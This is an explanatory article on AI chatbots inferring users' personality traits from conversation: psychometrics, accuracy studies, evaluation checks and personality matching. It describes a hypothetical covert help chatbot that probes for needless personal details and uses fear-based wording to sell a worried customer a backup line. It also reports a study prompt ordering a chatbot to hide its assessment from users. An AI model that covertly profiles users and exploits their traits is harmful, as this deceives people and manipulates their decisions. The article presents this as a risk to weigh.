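# Inferring users' personalities in conversation: benefits, risks and how to judge them

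## What personality inference is and where it enters a conversation

Personality inference is the automatic estimation of a person's character traits from their words, voice or behaviour, without a questionnaire. Research on it began around 2005 with programs that guessed people's traits from their writing, such as blog posts, and spread to social media profiles in the 2010s. Conversational agents, which are programs or robots that people talk or write to in ordinary language, can now infer personality too. People tell these agents a good deal about themselves in passing, and an agent can act on its estimate before the conversation ends.

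Whoever builds or buys an agent has to decide whether it should estimate its users' personalities and what it may do with the estimates. Both decisions depend on what psychologists mean by personality, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

The usual description of personality in this field is the Big Five, a set of five broad traits on which everybody falls somewhere between low and high. Psychologists reached it by way of the dictionary. As Völkel, Schödel and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Utilizing Personality Traits for Personalization in HCI*, explain, they assumed that the differences between people that matter most will have found their way into ordinary language, and they boiled a very long list of trait words down to a few dimensions. (HCI is human-computer interaction.) Typical behaviour for a high scorer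 on each trait might be:

- openness: picking up a book on a subject they know nothing about
- conscientiousness: paying the bill the day it arrives
- extraversion: chatting to strangers in a queue
- agreeableness: assuming that the friend who is late has a good reason
- neuroticism: lying awake over an email the boss has not answered. Its opposite is emotional stability.

The BFI-2, the second version of the Big Five Inventory, is a standard way to measure the five traits. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* sets out 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Six of the extraversion statements describe an extravert, such as "Is talkative", and six describe the reverse, such as "Tends to be quiet". The scorer subtracts each answer to the reversed statements from 6, then averages all twelve. A person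 who gives "Is talkative" a 2 and "Tends to be quiet" a 4 gets 2 points for each. If the twelve statements come to 30 points, the extraversion score is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, slightly to the introverted side of the midpoint, 3. The even split cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with almost anything, since a respondent who answers 4 throughout ends up with six 4s and six 2s, which average exactly 3.

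Each trait also divides into three narrower facets. Extraversion, for instance, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level. A person can be assertive without being especially sociable, and a single extraversion score doesn't show that difference. Soto and John renamed neuroticism "Negative Emotionality", because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness "Open-Mindedness", because laypeople tend to think openness means being outgoing. There are shorter forms with 30 and 15 statements, but the questionnaire's official page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, recommends the full one for most studies because it is more reliable.

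The result is a self-report score. Researchers usually judge personality inference by how closely a program's estimates follow these scores. They measure this with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, at 0 they are unrelated, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. The square of r is the share of the variance in one set of scores that the other explains.

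The questionnaires used to judge personality inferences are themselves somewhat imprecise. When 110 students took the BFI-2 a second time about eight weeks later, Soto and John found an average correlation of .80 between their two sets of scores. They also had people who knew another 184 students well, mostly friends and romantic partners, rate those students on the same questionnaire. These ratings correlated with the students' own at .56 on average, ranging from .42 to .69 depending on the trait. Squaring .56 gives .31, so even ratings from people close to the students explain less than a third of the variance in self-ratings, which is a useful comparison for claims that a program "knows" a user's personality.

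### Traits, passing states and opinions

Suppose that Ines, a customer whose home internet has failed, writes to her provider's help chatbot that she is furious, that the company is useless, and that this is the third failure since March. She gives the date and duration of each failure. Only part of her message is evidence about her personality.

Her fury is an emotion. According to Penn State's *What is an Emotion?*, a chapter of an open textbook, an emotion is set off by an event and lasts from seconds to a few minutes. A mood lasts for hours, days or even weeks, and the person usually cannot name its cause. A trait is a pattern of feeling, thinking and behaving that holds over years and across situations. Her view of the company is an opinion, which psychologists call an attitude. Opinions can last as long as traits, but an opinion is about a particular object. Ines may loathe one broadband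 company for a decade and be agreeable to everybody else. Only her neat record of dates might point to a trait, conscientiousness, and even that is a single act.

A single act is weak evidence of a trait because a trait is an average of someone's behaviour. *Traits and Types*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, notes that "an extravert isn't always extraverted". Over two weeks, an extravert behaves more sociably on average than an introvert, but the introvert is sometimes the livelier of the two. Psychologists call these momentary expressions of a trait states, and they have measured how much states vary by questioning people repeatedly during their daily lives. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work attributed 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in Big Five states to differences between people. The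 rest comes from the same person behaving differently from one moment to the next. Extraversion varies the most within a person, and agreeableness comparatively little.

Inferring personality is especially difficult for a help chatbot because it talks to each person once, briefly, when something has gone wrong. How someone behaves during fifteen angry minutes is poor evidence of how they behave on average.

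### The user's personality and the agent's

Estimating Ines's personality is different from giving the chatbot a personality, though discussions of "chatbot personality" often conflate the two. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) call the chatbot's side artificial personality: fairly stable patterns of behaviour that designers give a machine and that make it seem like an individual to its users. The definition does not assume that the machine has any inner experience. People also perceive a personality in a machine when its designers did not give it one.

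A company can write one personality for its agent, say patient and slightly formal, and use it with every customer without inferring their personalities. Inference becomes necessary when the agent's personality has to vary with the user, as in personality matching, where an extravert gets an outgoing agent and an introvert a reserved one.

Matching also assumes that the same personality scale works for people and machines, which is doubtful. In three experiments with 395 participants in total, Dregger and colleagues found that agreeableness and conscientiousness carried over in part to the way people perceive agents, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. When participants in the third experiment rated agents with the BFI-2, their answers were unreliable and formed no interpretable pattern. Even with a sound extraversion score for the user, a designer may have no good way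 to check that the agent's "extraversion" is the same trait.

### Five steps, taken openly and covertly

Between a user's first message and any effect on that user lie five steps, and the designer has a choice to make at each.

1. Draw out information. The agent can work with whatever users volunteer or put questions to them. Völkel and colleagues distinguish direct input, such as profiles and ratings, from indirect input, such as records of how somebody uses a service. Direct input is subjective and goes out of date; indirect input arrives without the user doing anything.
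2. Infer traits. A program turns the material into estimates, for all five traits or only the one that matters for the task. The designer could also offer a short questionnaire and skip the inference.
3. Store them. The estimate can vanish when the chat ends, stay in the chatbot's memory for next time, or go into a customer file that other departments read.
4. Adapt the agent. It can change its tone, the amount of detail, the order of its suggestions, or what it offers for sale.
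5. Observe the effect on the user. The company can measure whether the problem went away, whether the customer was satisfied, or whether the customer spent money, and tune the adaptation to whichever it picked.

In an open version, the chatbot starts by telling Ines that it can adjust its explanations to the kind of person she seems to be, and asks if she wants that. When she agrees, it estimates from her message that she is high in conscientiousness and high in neuroticism, and shows her both estimates in plain words. She accepts the first but deletes the second, saying that she was angry about the internet and is not a nervous person. The chatbot keeps the remaining estimate until the fault is fixed, as it told her it would. It sends her the whole repair procedure at once, in numbered steps with a reason for each, whereas another customer might get one instruction at a time. Afterwards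 it asks whether the instructions suited her.

In the covert version, Ines sends the same message and gets no notice. The chatbot asks how the failure has affected her work and whether she lives alone, though the repair requires neither answer. The program makes the same two estimates, but nobody corrects the second, so her customer file records her mood that afternoon as a lasting trait. When the connection is back, the chatbot offers her a backup line and dwells on how it would feel to be cut off again at the worst moment. A customer with a low neuroticism estimate sees a price comparison for the same product. Ines buys, the system logs the sale, and it uses the worried wording more often with customers who resemble her.

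Covert profiling means estimating a person's traits without telling them, and psychological targeting means fitting a persuasive message to the estimated traits. The covert chatbot did both, but a company can do one without the other. It could profile people secretly only to shorten its instructions, or target them with their full knowledge. The open and covert versions can use the same program to estimate traits. A designer can also be open about one thing and covert about another. For example, a company might tell users that its chatbot remembers them but not that it scores their traits.

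### Why anyone expected benefits

The hopes go back to experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University in the 1990s. Their idea, "computers are social actors", is that people apply to computers the social rules they have learned for dealing with each other. In the best-known test, a desktop computer taught participants some facts, quizzed them and praised its own teaching. The participants then rated it, on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it 5.6 on average and the others gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call such behaviour mindless, meaning that people do it without reflection. Participants in these studies denied that a computer deserved social treatment. The proposed evolutionary explanation was that the brain has no separate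 way of handling social signals from machines, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures gave them off.

That test had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA is the idea's acronym), repeated it as exactly as possible with 132 participants and found no difference, with a result of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, but acknowledges that today's participants may have been polite in both rooms because they assume all computers share their data. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on chatbots that run on large language models, expects the idea to hold for these chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and send richer social signals than desktops did. If novelty is the reason, though, the effect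 should fade as people get used to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also cautions that the original experiments mostly involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, unlike a chatbot that remembers its user. People may still plausibly respond socially to a chatbot, but a designer cannot use the 1990s results to predict how strongly or for how long.

The other half of the argument is the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which holds that people like those who resemble them. Among humans the evidence is substantial. In *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008) pooled 313 laboratory and field investigations and found that liking correlated at .47 with actual similarity and at .39 with perceived similarity. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) reasoned that if people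 treat computers socially and prefer people like themselves, they should prefer a computer with a personality like their own. An experiment with 48 participants supported this prediction. A rival hypothesis, complementarity, predicts the reverse, so that a disorganised person, for example, would want a well-organised machine. Dregger and colleagues report evidence for both, so even a perfect estimate of the user's traits would not settle whether a designer should copy them or balance them.

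Advocates hope that users will trust an agent more and find it easier to talk to if it infers their personality and adapts to it well, and that a companion robot will be better company for an older person living alone. Some of the expected gains don't depend on the agent resembling the user. Völkel and colleagues cite findings that conscientious people want depth when they look something up, while people low in emotional stability soon give up on a search that fails, so an agent could adjust how much detail it gives each of them. Because traits are fairly stable across situations, a service could also adapt to new users in their first session, before it has any record of their preferences. Companies expect more satisfied customers and more sales.

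Critics see risks in the same abilities. An estimate of somebody's neuroticism is sensitive information that the person may never have chosen to give. Völkel and colleagues note that users often underestimate how much personal information such systems use, and people cannot correct or delete a profile they do not know about. A company that picks which content, opinions and products each user sees can steer behaviour, and it could use a trait estimate to find where each person is most easily influenced. Critics fear this would enable manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it instead of offering reasons. Wrong estimates are also a worry because a misjudged user gets treatment meant for somebody else and cannot find out why.

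## Estimating personality from conversation and testing the estimate

Deciding whether an agent should act on personality estimates requires knowing how often they are wrong. Published correlations between inferred and self-report scores range from about zero to above .7. Better methods explain part of that range, but much of it depends on what people were talking about and whether anyone asked them about themselves.

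### Three ways to turn text into scores

The oldest method is to count kinds of words. Researchers sorted words into categories, such as words for emotions or family, counted how often each writer used each category, and looked for a formula that linked the counts to the writers' questionnaire scores. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) write in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* that this work on essays, blogs and social media found stable signs of personality in writing, though the effects were mostly modest. Word counts also ignore context, so "I was happy until you took over my contract" raises the count of happy words.

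A second method trains a model on labelled text, meaning text from people who have also filled in a self-report personality questionnaire. The model takes a transcript and outputs a score. The training software compares that score with the person's questionnaire score and adjusts the model to shrink the difference, repeating this over hundreds of transcripts. Researchers then test the model on people whose transcripts were not used in training. In a variant that needs less computation, an existing language model converts each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers fit only a simple formula that predicts the trait scores from those numbers.

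The third method skips training. A developer gives a large language model the text and asks it for scores. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model gets no worked examples. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, instructed the model to act as a social psychologist and give each trait a number between −0.5 and +0.5. The longer prompt in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025) lists the narrower facets of each trait before asking for ratings from 1 to 5. Because this method doesn't require questionnaires, a company can start profiling its customers without having tested the estimates.

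Much of the early evidence came from social media. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave two OpenAI models the latest 200 Facebook status updates of 1,000 users, in batches of 20. The inferred scores correlated with self-report scores at .27 on average for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, about the level that specially trained models had reached. For most traits, accuracy was close to its maximum well before the 200th update.

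However, people write Facebook updates for friends and finish them before the program reads them, whereas in a conversation the agent can ask questions. Chatbots did this before large language models were common. *Understanding ourselves through AI* (Lubag, 2024) describes a chatbot that used machine learning to infer traits from text interactions and was tested on more than a thousand undergraduates.

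### A chatbot that asks and a chatbot that only helps

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) measured how much a chatbot's questions affect the accuracy of personality estimates. They used GPT-4, now an old model, and 566 adults in the United States. Each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot and then filled in the full BFI-2.

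The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. In the assessment version, it had to hold a natural conversation while rating the user's Big Five traits. In the acquaintance version, it had to get to know the user as if the two had just met. In the assistant version, the instruction was only "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers also asked some participants to converse as they would with a new acquaintance and let the others use the chatbot however they liked. They randomly assigned participants to one of the six combinations (a 3×2 design). After each conversation, GPT-4 rated the transcript three times, from 1 to 5 on each trait, and the average was the inferred score.

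| Chatbot's instruction | Mean r | Lowest and highest r for a single trait | Pleasantness out of 7 (users told to converse / free to choose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the user | .443 | .245 to .640 | 5.9 / 5.6 |
| Get acquainted | .218 | .066 to .373 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Assist | .117 | −.004 to .209 | 5.6 / 5.5 |

Accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's instruction but did not differ significantly with what the researchers told the users. A correlation of .443 corresponds to about a fifth of the variance in self-report scores, and one of .117 to little more than 1 per cent. Ranking the traits by accuracy is harder. In the assessment version, the correlation for agreeableness was .474 among users told to converse and .245 among the rest, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so a gap of that size can easily be chance.

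Users did not find the probing chatbot systematically less pleasant than the one that merely got acquainted, and they rated both as more natural than the assistant. Peters and colleagues conclude that developers can steer a conversation towards personality "without the concern of alienating users". The experiment supports this only for users who don't know they are being assessed, because the profiling was covert. In the assessment prompt, the researchers told the chatbot that it must "under no circumstances" let users know about the evaluation. Participants had consented to take part in a study and knew that they were talking to an AI, but they did not know what the study was for.

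For a help chatbot, .117 is the most relevant of the three averages, since such a chatbot answers questions and seldom asks about the user's life. It may still underestimate how accurately the chatbot could infer personality in real use. The participants had no real problem to solve, and Peters and colleagues suggest that people who turn to a chatbot because they need help may reveal more about their circumstances. Peters and colleagues also regard their results as a lower bound because they used very simple prompts and short conversations.

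### What real chat logs give away

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) tested personality inference on conversations that people had held for their own purposes (*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*). They collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, about 93 per person. The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom and also took a standard personality test (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*). The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, to sort users into three classes on each trait.

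The models did better than random guessing in several cases but not all, with a best accuracy of 61 per cent. Desmarais reports that agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to infer, that conscientiousness was the hardest, and that longer chat histories gave better results. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Neuroticism is emotional stability reversed, so the two accounts agree on one trait. They differ on whether the other is agreeableness or extraversion, but both could be right if one ranks traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over guessing.

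The topic of the chat also mattered. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection were the most informative about extraversion, with accuracy 44 per cent better than the baseline in relative terms. With three equally common classes, a random guess is right 33.3 per cent of the time, so a 44 per cent improvement gives 33.3 × 1.44 = 48 per cent, not the 77 per cent that adding 44 percentage points would give. According to RBC-Ukraine, chats about religion were informative about conscientiousness.

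When the classes are unequal, the baseline rises. If half of all users fall into the middle class, a program that always answers "middle" is right 50 per cent of the time, and an accuracy of 61 per cent is only 11 points better. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) used 14,221 Reddit posts, of which 11,709 were labelled "conscientiousness absent". A program that always gave this answer would be 82 per cent accurate. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each class, which is the share of its members that the program finds. This program's recall would be 100 per cent for the "absent" class and zero for the "present" class.

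They tested GPT-4 and four small open models this way on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, asking only whether each trait was present or absent. No combination of model and prompt was reliable without training.

### Interviews, diaries and newer models

Results on spoken accounts conflict, though such accounts are richer than a help chat and should make the task easier. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Of these adults, 518 also had scores on the BFI-10, a ten-statement questionnaire. Three models scored the transcripts without training for the task, and their highest correlation with the questionnaire scores for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness. Telling the models to reason step by step before scoring did not help.

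Text length did make a difference. With transcripts cut to about 100 words, most correlations fell below .06. With about 1,000 words they reached .22, and full transcripts did not improve on that. Ines's message about her broadband is closer in length to the 100-word transcripts.

A newer model did no better on these interviews. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 518 transcripts to GPT-5 mini in 2026, and its best correlation was .158. But when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, the correlation reached .718 for conscientiousness and .631 for agreeableness. Both are higher than the .56 that Soto and John found between people's self-ratings and ratings by people close to them.

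There are several reasons not to take .718 as the new standard. The test group had only about 104 people, and the researchers divided the sample only once, so a different division might have given a different figure. Two training runs with the same settings gave .389 and .172 for extraversion, and both gave figures slightly below zero for openness. The sample also combined firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after injuries or other traumatic events, first-year students and adults from the community. If average traits differ between these groups, a trained model could score well by recognising firefighters from what they talk about, and it would then do much worse among customers of a single company. Zhu and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over equally to any one population.

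*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results without any training. Participants either said aloud whatever came to mind or recorded daily video diaries, and seven commercial models scored the text. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as ratings from acquaintances usually do, and averaging across the models gave the best results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that free narrative may reveal more than answers to an interviewer's questions, which would explain part of the gap. Their ten-statement questionnaire was also a noisy measure.

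The claim that AI judges people better than their friends do is based here on an indirect comparison. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a statement about this research, says that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family did. It also says that the study, which covered more than 160 people, did not test the models against friends' or relatives' judgements, so the comparison must use figures from other research on other people.

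In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) also tested a chatbot that asks questions to assess personality. In 20 short chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked each participant open questions, such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. A second copy of the model scored all 20 transcripts together. The correlations ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion, similar to those of the assessment version in the GPT-4 experiment. But only 33 people took part, so the measured correlation of .38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .04 to .64.

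All of these models have successors, and more capable ones may infer more from the same words. But they cannot recover what a user never expressed, and in these experiments, differences between conversations are larger than most differences between models.

### Scores that agree with each other and not with the person

A vendor may offer consistency as proof of quality, either because a model gives the same transcript the same score every time or because two models from different companies agree. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested this on two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users, running GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times on each user's posts for each year.

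Averaged over the ten runs, both models' estimates were almost perfectly repeatable. The models also agreed with each other, with correlations from .58 for neuroticism to .83 for extraversion with both years combined. They agreed far less with the users' self-reports. Even the combined estimates of both models correlated at only .23 with self-reported extraversion and .13 with self-reported neuroticism. Two models that learned from similar text can pick up the same cues and draw the same wrong conclusion from them. In the interviews, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o mini's estimates of conscientiousness were perfectly repeatable but correlated with self-report scores at .21 at best.

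Stability over time is a harder test, because the model has to produce the same estimate from different text. Marengo and colleagues averaged the two models' estimates and found correlations between .44 and .60 from one year's posts to the next. The two models' estimates from the same year's posts matched each other more closely than either model's estimates matched across years, so much of the instability came from what people happened to write.

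Ten runs on Ines's angry complaint would therefore reveal very little about her. A second conversation on a calm day would be a better test.

### Too high, too low, and for whom

Correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If a program rates everybody one point too low, the correlation is still perfect, because the order of the users has not changed. In the GPT-4 experiment, Peters and colleagues found that inferred scores on a scale from 1 to 5 were on average about 0.4 points too low for openness, 0.8 for agreeableness, 1.0 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. A user with a self-report score of 3.4 for neuroticism would typically get 1.8. An agent that gave extra reassurance only to users with inferred scores above the midpoint of 3 would therefore hardly ever give it.

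The direction of the error changes with the material, so subtracting a standard correction won't fix it. On Facebook posts, Peters and Matz found that GPT-4 rated neuroticism and extraversion too high and conscientiousness and agreeableness too low. Marengo and colleagues found the same pattern in Italian posts, except that average neuroticism was about right. In the interviews, Zhu and colleagues saw far too many high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The prompt also affects the results. When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed trait descriptions to their prompts, the models gave fewer invalid answers but leaned towards finding every trait present. A developer has to measure the error on the agent's own users, with the prompt the agent will use, and measure it again when either changes.

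Errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. Peters and Matz found that both OpenAI models made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 was also less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 was not. The correlations within each group did not differ significantly, so the models could rank men against other men about as well as they could rank women against other women. The difference in errors becomes unfair when a company applies one cut-off to everybody.

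In conversation the differences were mostly small, but some were clear. Peters and colleagues found that GPT-4 underestimated neuroticism by 1.7 points among younger participants and 1.4 among older ones. Its correlations for conscientiousness were .24 for people who earned less than $50,000 a year and .06 for those who earned more. The difference between income groups may well be due to chance, because the researchers compared correlations for five traits across five demographic divisions, and one or two of 25 comparisons will usually look significant by chance. They treat these results as preliminary. According to the University of Michigan, Wright and colleagues' much stronger results include no breakdown by age, gender or race.

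Most of this research is in English. The exceptions show that inference is possible in other languages but also that its errors need checking there:

- Czech: Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 155 people each wrote four short texts. GPT-4 often rated their traits "high" and rarely "low".
- Chinese: in research on counselling dialogues that they also review, correlations lay between .3 and .5, and the models needed at least 30 per cent of a dialogue before their estimates settled.
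- German: six chatbots and ten people judged self-descriptions by 70 authors. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports that the chatbots tended to rate the authors' openness and self-esteem higher than the human judges did.

The experiments used different people, texts and questionnaires, so their results cannot show whether a model is worse at estimating personality in Czech than in English. Researchers would have to test comparable conversations in both languages to find out.

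### The questionnaire is an imperfect yardstick

So far "error" has meant disagreement with a questionnaire, but questionnaires also contain errors, some of them random. One careless answer changes the score more when the questionnaire is shorter, and several of these studies used only two statements per trait. Random error in questionnaire scores lowers every correlation with them, even for a program that judges people perfectly.

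Statisticians can estimate the size of this effect by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Reliability is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when answers to statements about the same trait correlate more strongly. In the Italian data, the openness score had a reliability of only .42 and the measured correlation was .20. The corrected correlation is .20 ÷ √.42 = .31, the figure Marengo and colleagues report. Corrected figures are legitimate, but a buyer comparing two products has to know whether each vendor is quoting a corrected or uncorrected one.

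The correction does not account for people who misjudge themselves or want to look good. Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation "inherently circular", because nobody can observe a person's true personality and compare both scores with it. Zhu and colleagues say their model predicts self-report scores and does not measure personality directly.

Personality estimates can also be compared with ratings by friends. For 68 of the Facebook users, Peters and Matz had a friend's ratings on a ten-item questionnaire. On average, these ratings correlated at .30 with the users' own scores and at .28 with GPT-4's estimates. Peters and Matz conclude that the model is on a par with human observers. Soto and John's figure of .56 came from the full BFI-2 and from people who knew the participants well. A claim that a model is as accurate as a friend can therefore refer to a correlation of .30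 or .56, depending on the friend and the questionnaire.

Behaviour is a useful third standard because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the user. Wright and colleagues found that the models' trait scores predicted daily behaviours and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that the scores contain real information about people. It doesn't show that the program's estimate of a particular trait is right when it differs from the user's own view.

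Users' own ratings of their profiles are weaker evidence that the estimates are correct. The 33 participants in the Gemini experiment saw their scores from the chats and from the questionnaire, and rated both about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The two sets of scores correlated at only .38 to .58, so many people must have received noticeably different profiles and found both convincing.

### What a correlation means for a thousand users

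Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to translate them into numbers of people. Suppose an agent does the simplest thing possible with a trait and treats users above the median one way and users below it another. If inferred and self-report scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), the share of users on the correct side is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. When both scores are rescaled to have a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the inferred score Z is rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X is the self-report score and Y is noise unrelated to it. If each user is plotted as a point (X, Y), the points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. The program puts a user on the wrong side when X and Z have opposite signs. These users lie in two wedges between the lines X = 0 and Z = 0, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together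 the wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the share of users on the correct side is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

| Source of the score | r | On the correct side of the median | Wrong per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0 | 50% | 500 |
| GPT-4 merely assists | .117 | 53.7% | 463 |
| GPT-4 gets acquainted | .218 | 57.0% | 430 |
| GPT-4 assesses the user | .443 | 64.6% | 354 |
| Ratings by people who know the user well | .56 | 68.9% | 311 |
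| The same questionnaire eight weeks later | .80 | 79.5% | 205 |

Out of every thousand people, an ordinary help chatbot would thus misplace 463, which is 37 fewer than a coin flip would. Even the version that spent the whole conversation probing for personality would misplace more than a third. The questionnaire is itself an imperfect standard, since the last row shows that a fifth of users would land on the other side of the median if they took it again. The table's figures also apply only if the developer splits the inferred scores at their own median. A split at the midpoint of the scale would do worse whenever the scores run too high or too low.

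Most of the misplaced users are near the middle, where the mistake matters less. A company might therefore act only on extreme scores, such as those of the tenth of users with the highest inferred neuroticism. Under the same assumptions, most of the users it picks would not belong to the most neurotic tenth. About 29 per cent would at r = .443 and about 14 per cent at r = .117, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

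Weak estimates can still be useful to a company with millions of users, because a small advantage adds up across them even when the program is wrong about many of them. Desmarais reports that the researchers behind the ChatGPT log study see a similar pattern in the dangers, with quite small risks to individuals but "major risks at large scale". Low accuracy doesn't protect people from a system that a company can profit from on average, and it makes the system harder to defend to those it has misjudged.

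### Checks before anyone uses a score

An assessor can ask the vendor or developer for the following evidence.

1. Results from the same kind of conversation. A correlation from video diaries or a 20-question interview says little about a help chat. The test conversations should match the real ones in purpose and length.
2. A separate correlation for every trait the agent will use, with its margin of error, from people whose data played no part in training. An average can conceal a trait that the program cannot infer at all, as happened with openness in the interviews. With 100 test users, a measured correlation of .30 could be anything from about .11 to .47.
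3. For a system that sorts people into classes, the size of each class, the accuracy of always choosing the largest one, and the share of each class that the system finds.
4. The average inferred score beside the average self-report score for the same users, preferably from a full-length questionnaire. Cut-offs should come from this comparison and not from the midpoint of the scale.
5. Scores from at least two conversations with the same person on different days and about different things. Repeated runs on one transcript don't count.
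6. Both the size of the errors and the correlations, broken down by age, gender and language, with enough people in each group to detect a difference.
7. A tested rule for when the system should give no score. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, since ChatGPT often attached high confidence to estimates from too little text, as 360info reports. A minimum amount of relevant text, set by experiment, is safer.
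8. A new round of tests whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt.
9. A comparison with simply asking. A user who wants a personalised agent can openly fill in the 15-statement form of the BFI-2. If the inferred score is no more accurate than those 15 answers, the main thing that inference adds is the ability to do without the user's cooperation.

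## Matching the agent's personality to the user's to gain trust

An estimate of someone's personality is worth having only if the agent can do something useful with it. The best-known proposal is personality matching, in which the agent takes on a personality like the user's in the hope that the user will trust it more. Developers can now give an agent a recognisable personality with a page of instructions, but it is much less certain that resembling the user earns trust. The main experiments took users' traits from questionnaires, so they show what matching could achieve if personality inference were as good as a questionnaire.

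### Writing a personality into a prompt

Before large language models, researchers usually gave a chatbot a personality by writing its lines by hand. The extraverted and introverted versions gave the same information, but the extraverted one was wordier and used more emojis and exclamation marks. Developers now describe the personality in the system prompt, the instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message.

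One method is to give the model a character to play and a short biography. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, review evidence that such characters introduce stereotypes. In one case, models repeatedly portrayed women as graphic designers and illustrators. Rahman and Desai prefer to describe the traits directly with adjectives from personality research, such as "talkative" and "cooperative".

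Rahman and Desai's prompts have two parts for every trait. One describes how the agent behaves, in sentences that begin with "You". The other sets its writing style, including tone, hedging and punctuation, because models that received only trait descriptions did not always show the traits outside a questionnaire. Each of the five traits can be low, medium or high, which makes 243 possible personalities. To check the prompts, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer a personality questionnaire under all 243. Of the 1,215 trait scores, 92 per cent fell in the intended third of the scale. All 93 misses were traits that should have been medium, and none was off by more than half a point.

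In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) built a similar prompt for GPT-5 from the extraversion statements of the BFI-2 and research on how introverts and extraverts write. The extraverted version scored 5.00 on the questionnaire's extraversion scale and the introverted version scored 1.27. A separate copy of GPT-5 identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations.

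Both checks rely on a model's answers, and users may notice less. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* points out that enthusiasm is obvious within a few hundred words, whereas introversion consists largely of what an agent leaves out, which is hard to spot in a ten-minute chat. Traits are also hard to change one at a time. When Eder and colleagues changed GPT-5's extraversion, its scores on the other four traits shifted too. Higher extraversion went with higher agreeableness, so a designer who asks for an introverted agent may also get a slightly less friendly one.

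### Measuring how similar the user and the agent are

Under the simplest measure, the user and the agent match if they fall in the same category, such as extravert. The measure treats a user who scores 3.1 on extraversion the same as one who scores 4.9, and it usually covers only one trait.

Rahman and Desai instead measure the distance between the two personalities across all five traits:

alignment = 1 − √(Σ(Pᵢ − Cᵢ)²) / √80

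Here Pᵢ is the user's score on trait i, from 1 to 5, and Cᵢ is the agent's setting, which is 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. The two can differ by at most 4 points on a trait, so the squared differences across the five traits can't add up to more than 5 × 4² = 80. Dividing by √80 keeps the result between 0 (opposites) and 1 (identical).

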